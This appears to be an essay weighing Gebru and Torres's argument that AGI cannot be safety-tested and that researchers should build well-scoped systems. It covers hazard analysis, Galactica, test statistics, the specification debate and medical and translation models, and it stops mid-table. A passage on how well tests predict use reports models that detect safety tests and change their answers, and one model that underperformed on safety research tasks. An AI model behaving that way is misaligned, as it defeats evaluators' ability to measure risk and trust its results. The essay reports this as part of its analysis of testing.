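# Gebru and Torres's case for well-scoped AI systems instead of AGI

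## What Gebru and Torres argue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hoped-for AI system that could do most or all of the mental tasks people can do. The field has no agreed definition of it, but many AI organisations, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, name it as their goal. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that they should give up this goal. They argue that AGI has no defined use, so engineers cannot properly test it for safety, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

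Gebru founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of the large technology companies. She previously co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023). Torres writes on the history and ethics of human extinction and spent years in one of the movements the paper criticises.

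Gebru presented the argument in talks in 2023, about a year before the paper appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. At Stanford in February 2023, she asked why anyone would want to build an "undefined system that kind of sounds like a god". She called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice" and said that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems". A well-scoped system is built for a stated task, stated users and stated conditions. In April she spoke online to Middlebury College. *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, a student's account of the visit (Macalintal, 2023), reports that she compared several definitions of AGI to show that the term is not well defined.

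Most of the paper is instead about why so many people in AI treat AGI as the obvious goal. Gebru and Torres trace that goal to Anglo-American eugenics through seven overlapping movements, a thesis that has its own critics. They call the movements TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At a public event in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience, because listing every movement each time an influential person came up had made the draft unmanageable.

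### How the builders define AGI

Gebru and Torres quote four definitions of AGI from people who want to build it or have written about it at length, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, describes a computer that can think in real time at least as well as a smart, well-educated person, and excludes physical abilities. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, describe a program that solves complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, define AGI as "a universal algorithm for learning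 and acting in any environment".

These definitions describe different machines. Software that outperformed people at most paid work and had no feelings would meet OpenAI's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's. A program with the abilities of one clever graduate might meet Voss's definition but be useless in most of the environments that Russell and Norvig's definition covers.

Other AI developers also describe AGI in different ways. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", that also separated narrow, task-specific systems from general ones.

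### The argument step by step

The engineering argument has six steps:

1. Engineers show that a system is safe by testing it against a stated use and stated conditions.
2. The builders of AGI mean it for any task in any circumstance.
3. So nobody can appropriately test AGI for safety.
4. Trying to build a system that nobody can appropriately test is an unsafe practice.
5. Engineers can test systems for defined tasks, and such systems can do useful work.
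6. So researchers should build those systems and stop trying to build AGI.

Steps 1 and 3 stay close to the abstract, where Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate systems with specific applications, but not "undefined systems like 'AGI'". Gebru made the claim in step 4 at Stanford. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that the paper makes the same claim about any attempt at an "everything system". Step 6 is the abstract's closing request that researchers work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

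Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, illustrates step 1 with speech recognition. The input is speech, the output is text, and people know how the two should relate. A tester can therefore collect recordings of the kinds of people who will use the product, in the kinds of rooms where they will use it, write out the correct transcripts, and count the product's mistakes. (Engineers of automated vehicles call stated conditions like these the operational design domain.) With ChatGPT, Gebru says, "we have no idea" what the relationship should be, since it can take any kind of input and produce any kind of output.

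In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that they did significantly better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women, as Macalintal recounts. Because the products had a defined task, the two researchers could measure how badly they performed it and for whom. But the products were already on the market. Step 5 is thus a claim about what engineers can test, and a well-scoped system can be thoroughly tested and still be harmful. Gebru would agree, since in *Frugal AI* she counts surveillance and face recognition, both defined tasks, among the "bad things" in computer vision, her own specialty.

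Step 2 is less secure than it looks. Of the four definitions, only Russell and Norvig's uses the word "any". OpenAI's uses "most", and Pennachin and Goertzel's uses "a variety". Most economically valuable work covers an enormous range of tasks, but somebody could at least begin to list the jobs and test a system on each. Gebru and Torres could answer that the list would be too long, or the conditions of each job too open, for the tests to mean much, but that claim about the practical limits of testing would need its own evidence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people talk about AGI, shares their view that AGI has no agreed definition, but lists them among the sceptics who risk treating the idea they attack as more uniform than it is.

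The word "appropriately" in step 3 also matters, because Gebru and Torres claim that no set of tests is appropriate for a product with no stated purpose. This is compatible with the fact that companies test their models.

They also apply the argument to existing systems. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, they write that the quest for a machine-god has produced "current (real, non-AGI) systems that are unscoped and thus unsafe". An unscoped system is one that its makers offer for any task, without stating where people should use it. The paper's examples include Galactica, a Meta model for scientific text whose public demonstration lasted three days. The criticism also applies to today's general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which one developer trains and many people use for many tasks.

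This extension makes the argument more useful, because it no longer depends on AGI being possible. Gebru dismisses the idea of AGI. In the podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls telling reporters, "Magical machine gods don't exist." People who agree with her can still object to a chatbot sold for every purpose, and so can people who expect AGI within a few years.

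Gebru and Torres add that the training datasets for such models are so large that builders are less likely to document or understand them. If developers don't know what a model was trained on, they cannot be sure that the test questions were new to it, and a high score may reflect memorization. In a June 2026 interview with Scientific American (Satyanarayana, 2026, *Timnit Gebru*), Gebru called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that researchers were neglecting basic practices such as keeping training data out of their tests. More careful developers could fix sloppy testing, but if step 3 is correct, no amount of care would fix the problem it describes.

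### Two meanings of "undefined"

The word "undefined" covers two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first, which Gebru made at Middlebury, is that people do not agree on what AGI means. The four definitions are good evidence for this. The second is that AGI has no bounded use, because nobody has said which tasks it is and isn't for.

Whether a term has an agreed definition is a separate question from whether the systems it describes can be tested. There is no agreed definition of a sport utility vehicle, but manufacturers still crash-test them because each model is a particular vehicle for carrying people on roads. Russell and Norvig's universal algorithm is a fairly clear idea, yet it is the hardest of the four to test because "any environment" excludes nothing. If every company adopted DeepMind's six levels, they would find it easier to agree on whether someone had built AGI, but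 testers would still not know which uses to test it for.

Only the complaint about bounded use supports step 3. The disagreement over definitions is a reason to distrust announcements that AGI is near, and perhaps to doubt that its builders know what they want, but it does little to show that a given system can't be tested.

The abstract's phrase "work on defined tasks" could mean that researchers should build a separate system for each task from the start, or it could also allow people to use a general-purpose model for one defined task. For example, a hospital could use such a model only to summarise discharge letters, and could check the summaries against the letters. Gebru's later remarks favour the first, stricter reading. In *Frugal AI*, she says that someone interested in radiology should have the data and work out "what specific thing you're trying to build the model for". The looser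 reading is much easier for the industry to accept, and it would leave the large general models in place.

### The burden of proof

Even if step 3 is right and nobody can show that AGI is safe, a system that nobody can test might still turn out to be harmless. The conclusion that AGI should not be built therefore also requires a rule about who has to prove what.

Drug regulators apply one such rule. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must produce evidence that the medicine is safe enough for the condition it treats. Step 3 is decisive under a rule like that. Most ordinary software is sold under a more permissive rule, which lets the maker go ahead unless someone shows that the product does harm. Step 3 is then little more than a reason for caution. A regulator might also weigh the likely harms against the likely benefits, in which case much would depend on how much useful work the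 general system could do that narrower ones could not.

The abstract contains no such rule, but Gebru has stated her position elsewhere. At the 2023 event, she wanted regulators to make companies "prove to us that you're not using people's stolen data", according to Truthdig. She was talking about data, but the principle applies easily to safety too. Macalintal reports that in a 2020 lecture on computer vision, Gebru called for a system that investigates algorithms and their side effects before their release. She takes the same position on whether AGI is possible. She told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she replies that she is not the person they should be asking.

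A reader can accept all of this and still doubt step 4, which is about building. The rule for medicines restricts sale, but it lets a company develop a compound not yet shown to be safe and test it under supervision, because testing produces the evidence. Applied to AI, the same rule would stop companies from offering an unscoped system to the public, but not obviously from working on one in a laboratory.

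Gebru and Torres also object to how these systems are built. They cite the environmental harm from training very large models, which they say falls hardest on marginalised groups, and the treatment of the people who prepare the data. Globaia repeats one of their examples, of Kenyan workers who earned as little as US$1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. These objections are serious, but they don't bear on whether anyone can test the finished system. They would apply equally to a well-scoped system built the same way, and less to a general system whose maker limited the environmental harm and paid workers fairly.

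### Gebru's statements since the paper

*Frugal AI*, published in February 2026, is the fullest of Gebru's later statements on scope. In the 2024 abstract, she and Torres wrote that engineers could not appropriately test undefined systems. She goes further in *Frugal AI*, saying that the prevailing approach is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task". She compares it to designing a transport device that must carry one person or a hundred, move helicopters, and travel by land, sea and any other imaginable way. She says no engineer works like that. In her view, building tools for specific tasks is ordinary engineering practice, and AI has recently departed from it.

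Gebru's main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. She says older speech recognisers made mistakes but did not invent whole passages. She describes a case in which a speaker said something like "I think he was wearing a necklace" and Whisper produced a transcript about a man with a "terror knife" killing people. She adds that doctors have used the model to transcribe patient notes, and that nobody can check what the patient said if the recording isn't kept.

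The example shows that a model built to do several things can introduce a fault that single-purpose tools did not have. It supports step 3 less well, because transcription is a defined task with a right answer, and comparing the transcript with the speech revealed the invented passage. Whisper looks more like a system that people used in clinics without enough testing than one that nobody could test.

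Gebru proposes a federation of small organisations that each know one setting well, rather than smaller versions of ChatGPT. "Why do we need chatbots?" she asks. She names Te Hiku Media, which builds tools for the Māori language in New Zealand; Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages; and Ghana NLP. They would share data and offer customers a single interface, so a client who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages would not have to approach each group separately. She was already describing this work in *Maybe These Systems Shouldn't Exist*, a podcast episode of July 2025, where she also worried that companies often design current systems in ways that encourage people to trust them too much.

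Gebru's forthcoming book, *Deep Unlearning*, will make the case at greater length. The publisher describes it as part memoir and part manifesto, and plans to release it on 16 February 2027. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists the book under an earlier title, *The View from Somewhere*.

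## Whether a system with no defined use can be tested for safety

Gebru and Torres draw on the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf for the engineering behind steps 1 to 3. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf complains that AI developers have borrowed the terms and techniques of safety engineering without understanding their limits. She proposes a method that starts from what a system is for.

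### Hazards and operating conditions

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Engineers assess risk by combining the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies pictures of skin as cancerous or benign. The hazard is that its training images don't properly represent some groups of patients, so it may miss a cancer on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this 2B on a scale adapted from a US military safety standard, where 2 means critical harm and B means a probable hazard. Engineers would then try to reduce the risk and rate it again, repeating this until they found the remaining risk acceptable.

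She could not have given that rating without knowing what the program was for. The same gap in the training images would matter far less in an app that sorted holiday photographs.

Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the makers intended. A system can meet its specification, the written statement of what it must do and under which conditions, and still hurt people. Engineers therefore look for harms the system could cause when it works correctly as well as when it breaks down. Without a specification, they don't know what working correctly would mean.

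Khlaaf describes the conditions of use with the operational design domain (ODD), a concept from automated driving. Evidence that a car drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather does not show that it can handle city streets or a storm. Her version for AI covers the application, the people who use the system or are affected by it, their protected characteristics (such as race and disability), the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through combinations of these and ask what could go wrong in each.

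General-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude had no operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf says this made their risk "intractable" to evaluate, because they had so many applications. She compares them with aircraft, where regulators certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

This supports a weaker conclusion than step 3. Khlaaf describes a problem of quantity, which more testers or better automated tests would reduce. She also doesn't think an ODD solves everything, since the designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns, and she regards estimating the probability of its failures as an open problem. Someone assessing a narrow AI system has fewer hazards to consider but may still have to guess how likely some of them are.

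### Galactica

Meta's Galactica is the paper's example of what can go wrong. In *Galactica* (2022), its developers wrote that they wanted "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks". They trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta said it could summarise literature, solve mathematical problems, generate wiki articles, write scientific code, annotate molecules and proteins, "and more".

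Galactica, like other language models, learned by repeatedly guessing missing words, which The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares to a fill-the-blank game. A model can become good at this game by producing text that sounds right, whether or not it is true. Users soon found that Galactica produced plausible falsehoods, and Meta took down the public demonstration on 17 November 2022 after an outcry.

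Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". But people can misuse a system only if it has a proper use, and a list of uses that ends in "and more" excludes nothing. On this point, the example supports Gebru and Torres's argument well.

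Galactica is weaker as an example of a system that nobody could test. Testers can check whether a cited article exists and whether most mathematical answers are right. Meta's researchers had tested the model on citations, stereotypes and toxic language. In their model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Galactica 120B*, they warned that there were "no guarantees of truthful output". But they had too little evidence about the good and harm that public use would cause. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, a commentary on DeepLearning.AI's site, admired the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo.

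### What a clean test record proves

A short calculation shows why tests need to resemble use. Suppose testers pick 3,000 cases independently and at random from the use they expect, and the system fails in none of them. If its true failure rate in that use is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is very close to 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

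The bound holds only for use that resembles the tests. If 5% of real use does not, the testers have no evidence about that 5%, and the system might fail every time. The overall bound is then 95% of 0.1%, plus the whole 5%, which comes to about 5.1%. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps:

| Share of real use unlike the tests | Bound after 3,000 clean tests | Bound after 3 million clean tests |
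|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

These are the worst rates consistent with the test results, and the true rates may be much lower. A system with an ODD can also refuse work outside it, as when an automated car hands control back to the driver in heavy snow. An unscoped system has no such boundary, and its seller may not know whether the unfamiliar share is 1% or 20%.

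Companies with popular chatbots can partly solve this problem by drawing their tests from users' real requests, so that the tests resemble actual use even though nobody defined it in advance. But they can only do this after people have started using the product, and next year's users may want different things. A random sample will also contain few of the rare requests where a mistake could kill someone. And the testers still have to decide what counts as a failure, which is easy for a speech transcript but much harder for advice about a divorce.

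Khlaaf would probably think even the 0.1% bound is too generous. Hardware can fail at random, but she points out that software failures are systematic because they come from design faults. A clean test record may mean only that the testers never created the conditions that trigger the fault.

### Definitions of AGI as a reply

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that people can define AGI and measure progress towards it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of an educated adult. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its risks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the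 total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with both getting zero for storing long-term memories.

For anyone who accepts the definition, this answers the complaint that AGI has no clear meaning, but not everyone will accept it. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that such disagreement is to be expected, because people's political, social and ethical values shape their ideas of intelligence. The industry has not settled on a test either. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

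As with DeepMind's six levels, though, agreement on this definition would not limit what AGI is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure cognitive abilities, not specialised, economically valuable know-how. Their sample questions include what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete and what net force acts on an object moving at constant velocity. A person could answer all such questions correctly and still be a dangerous anaesthetist, so hospitals require other evidence before they let anyone treat patients.

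### Setting the scope for each deployment

A better objection comes from Khlaaf's own method. She says that a general model deployed in many domains must have a risk assessment for each intended use. She also thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating such models for every conceivable task first. If so, the model itself need not be narrow. Steelmakers test the strength of their steel without knowing every structure it will be used in, and engineers then check each bridge. Similarly, a hospital that used a general-purpose model only to summarise discharge letters could define and test that use.

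Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, show why the deployment matters. The model scored 62.7% when the organisers ran it with their standard software. The AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A hospital that relied on either score without knowing the set-up could badly misjudge the system it was buying.

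Gebru and Torres could reply that the comparison with steel assumes the supplier can state the material's relevant properties and keep them stable. The hospital may not know what the developer trained the model on, and if the developer updates the model, the hospital's tests may no longer apply. The hospital would also have to enforce its own limits, because if staff can type anything into the tool, some will eventually ask it about a drug dose.

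This objection refutes the claim that every safe system must start as a narrow model. It does not help a company that sells the public a chatbot for any purpose, because nobody has set a scope for the chatbot. If the company set one, it would be doing much of what Gebru and Torres ask.

### Testing for harms instead of uses

Developers can also list a few outcomes that would be terrible in any deployment, such as help with a biological weapon, and test whether a model can produce them. They don't need to know who will use the model or why. In 2025 an AI agent finished among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A result like that gives developers important information about the risk of misuse.

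In the best case, such tests show that a model lacks the ability to help with a weapon, so it will not help anyone, whatever they ask. Step 3 is wrong for that harm. But the testers must be confident that they drew out the model's full ability, and the argument no longer holds once a model gains the ability to help. It also doesn't cover ordinary harms, such as the invented passages in a doctor's notes that worry Gebru.

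When a model has a dangerous ability, developers can monitor it, restrict who has access, and put guards around its outputs. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, argued for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They think engineers need to understand critical parts almost completely and cannot understand AI components that well, so they should trust those components as little as possible and put simpler systems around them. They acknowledge that a guard often needs AI itself to perceive its surroundings, since a program that stops a car before it hits a pedestrian must first recognise the pedestrian.

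A guard also needs a standard for what to block. Vice reports that the computer scientist Willie Agnew looked at people's experiences with Galactica and noted that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. If a filter was responsible, it kept an important medical subject out of a model for science. A list of intended uses that included medicine would have made the mistake easy to spot.

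Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khlaaf counts safety cases among the techniques engineers need. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed a version for both narrow and general-purpose AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their method doesn't require a list of every use, but it does require attention to the context of use. A developer could have a convincing case that a model will not help terrorists make a weapon but none that it gives good medical advice.

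### Byrnes and Achiam on specifications

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of Gebru and Torres's premise but draws a different conclusion from it. He used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument that had to work in the sun's corona. They knew what each part was supposed to do. For example, a sensor might have to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, within a stated margin of error and range of conditions.

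Byrnes says nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founded and ran a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist. Byrnes thinks people would value AGI precisely because it could work out what to do when they did not know themselves.

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Byrnes replied to him, disagrees. He thinks people who worry about AI catastrophe make a serious mistake when they dismiss specifications, and he has suggested one of about 300 pages. AI companies already write long documents on how a model should behave, for example when someone asks it for medical advice or a weapon. Like a professional code for lawyers, these documents specify conduct but leave the tasks open, and testers can check a model's behavior against them.

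Achiam and Khlaaf also worked together, with others, on a 2022 hazard analysis for language models that write code. Khlaaf built her 2023 framework partly on that analysis, but objected that it left unclear how to assess risk across many applications. By her standard, even if a model followed every page of a 300-page specification, that would not establish safety, because assessors would still have to look for the harms that could result.

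Byrnes's reply to Achiam concerns distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and conditions in use. He compares AGI to a car tested only at low speed on a warm, dry, indoor track. It might work 99.99% of the time there and fail in cold rain. An instruction not to break the law is a loose specification, but nobody knows how to build an AGI that would reliably follow it in a world the AGI was changing. Testing weaker systems first would help only if the lessons carried over to stronger ones.

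So the dispute is mainly about whether tests can show that a model will follow good rules in new situations, and less about whether someone can write those rules. Achiam's approach looks reasonable for systems whose work resembles what testers have seen. Byrnes has the better argument about an autonomous system that would invent new businesses and technologies, although nobody has yet built one. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI, but Byrnes expects companies to keep trying because the potential profits are enormous. He concludes that safety will depend on a much deeper understanding of how these systems work, which would let people predict behaviour they could not test.

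### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, supports some of this worry. It describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose models, where benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). According to the summary in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before release do not always predict real-world behaviour either.

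Some of the gap is ordinary distribution shift. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that models are less reliable in projects with many steps and perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A developer can shrink this part of the gap by testing in more languages and on longer projects. Task-specific systems also fail when conditions change, though a general model will face more kinds of conditions.

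These findings do not establish step 3. A test that does not always predict behaviour can still be useful, and the warning about benchmarks applies to people who rely on benchmarks alone. The findings do weaken any company's claim that a high score proves its model is safe for everyone.

AAP reports that some models can now tell whether they are in a test or in real use and can change their behaviour accordingly, a problem that is harder to fix with more tests. By early December 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models increasingly detected safety tests and adapted their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page. In the calculation above, such a model could pass all 3,000 tests and the share of real use unlike them could still be 100%. A simple speech recogniser cannot do this, but a hospital's letter-summarising tool might if it ran on a general-purpose model, so giving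 the tool a defined use would not remove the problem.

A model can also do worse work than it is capable of. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #194* (2026). If a model did the same in a test for dangerous abilities, the testers would underestimate the risk.

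## Whether task-specific systems can replace general ones

Step 5 contains two claims: that systems for defined tasks are safer, because engineers can test them, and that such systems can do the useful work people want from AI. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

### Lesan and the paper's own case

One of the paper's examples is Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. According to Globaia, Lesan's chief technology officer said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, even though the large models performed poorly in those languages.

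Lesan's founders had to find data that was not online. The Tigrinya Wikipedia had only 217 articles when Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021) described the system in *Lesan*. The founders obtained books and magazines from libraries and media companies, and wrote their own software to read scanned pages in the Ethiopic script. They then asked expert evaluators to choose 20 news stories and rate each system's translations from 0 (wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent), without knowing which system had produced them. From Tigrinya into English, Lesan averaged 2.78 for individual sentences and Microsoft 2.01. From English into Tigrinya, Lesan averaged 2.33 and Microsoft 2.32. From English into Amharic, Lesan averaged 3.25 and Google 2.98.

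A company's test of its own product on 20 stories is modest evidence, but the result has a plausible explanation. Gebru said in the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* that people at a company focused on Ethiopian languages "understand the sources of the data and what they mean".

Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) show what can happen without that knowledge in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, which examines No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a Meta model that translates 200 languages. Almost half of the Amharic sentences in one of its datasets came with a web address, and eight websites supplied a fifth of those. None of the eight carries Amharic text written by people, so the model probably learned from the output of other translation software. The paper also reports scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human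 translation on a scale from 0 to 100. NLLB scored at most 8.1 when translating from English into everyday Twi, a Ghanaian language, while Khaya, a local system from Ghana NLP, scored 15.2. But Google Translate beat Khaya in three of the four tests, including by 18.4 to 8.3 on news translated into English.

Like Lesan, NLLB and Google Translate are translation systems with a defined task. They differ from Lesan mainly in how many languages they cover and how carefully their makers chose the data. Lesan's results therefore support Gebru's case for local knowledge much more than her case against general-purpose models.

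The paper's point about documentation has a similar limit. Large datasets are harder to inspect than small ones. The publisher of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images used to train image generators, took it down in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. But a system with a single task can still have an enormous dataset, as NLLB does. As for cost, Gebru says DAIR could buy a computing cluster for $400,000 that would cost almost $2 million a year to rent in the cloud, but this is a good argument for owning computers whether they run task-specific or general systems.

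### Narrow systems that did harm

A narrow system is not necessarily safe, as Gebru and Buolamwini's study *Gender Shades* (2018) showed. It tested whether face-analysis products correctly classified people as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

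Those figures are now out of date. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. IBM left the general face-recognition business in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender.

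Because the task was defined, the companies knew what to fix, and outsiders could check whether they had fixed it.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a narrow system that failed in hospitals. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic had reported that the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

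Outsiders ran this test only after hospitals had adopted the model. A narrow program that helps people design something useful may also help them design something harmful.

Outsiders can also give a general-purpose model a defined task and count its mistakes, and many do, but the count covers a smaller share of what the product does. The gender classifier did little besides classify gender, so the audit covered nearly everything it was for. An equally careful audit of a chatbot's medical answers would leave its legal advice unexamined.

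### Medicine

Two recent studies compared OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature to answer physicians' clinical questions, with leading general models and reached opposite results. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that the general models did better. Nature Medicine published an updated version in 2026. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on questions physicians had asked in their work.

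In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found instead that physicians rated OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, as more accurate than general models. The study used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty, 149 in all, compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. Against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together, OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini did about as well as each other.

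Both studies have weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. About half of those who did already had OpenEvidence accounts, and the company's lead was smaller among those without accounts. The researchers also gave the general models little medical prompting. Feng and colleagues say that in the Nature Medicine study, 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately against a fixed rubric. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version complained of "fundamental flaws" in the study's design but conceded that the basic finding might be right.

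The physicians' questions in the Nature Medicine study came from an organisation's ChatGPT account, so each kind of product won on questions from its own users. The source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI that both used. General models scored higher on its rubrics, but physicians who compared the answers side by side preferred OpenEvidence. Neither result shows which tool is better for patients, and the journalist Simon Spichak reports a lack of independent evidence that either kind is.

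Both sides can have a case, partly because specialising usually improves a given model but a much larger general model can still beat it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found general models ahead, with GPT-5.2 at 39.2%, well above the best medical model. But MedGemma 27B, a fairly small medical model, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found that the extra medical training helped on most datasets. It predicts further gains from giving medical training to the best general models.

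If "work on defined tasks" is read more strictly, to mean a separate system for each task, almost none of this is evidence for Gebru and Torres. OpenEvidence, for example, takes free-text questions from every branch of medicine. Its users and their purpose limit its scope, but it is otherwise much like a chatbot.

Breast-cancer screening is closer to what Gebru means when she talks about radiology. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in The Lancet Oncology on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening supported by an AI system that reads mammograms. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support. This is better evidence of benefit than any of the chatbot comparisons, and the trial was possible because everyone agreed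 on what the system was for.

### Translation for smaller languages

General models remain weak in many African languages. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 general models on 43 Ghanaian languages, using 300 Bible sentences for each language. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 26.9 out of 100 on two automatic measures. The comparison included no specialised systems, so it does not show whether they would do better.

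Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues (2025), in *Ibom NLP*, compared task-specific and general systems on four Nigerian languages: Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro. They further trained M2M-100, a small translation model, on about 331,000 English-Efik sentence pairs, most of them religious, and then on 1,000 pairs for each language. The general models received either no examples or a handful in the prompt. The scores below measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

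| System | From English | Into English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, trained in two stages | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.5 |
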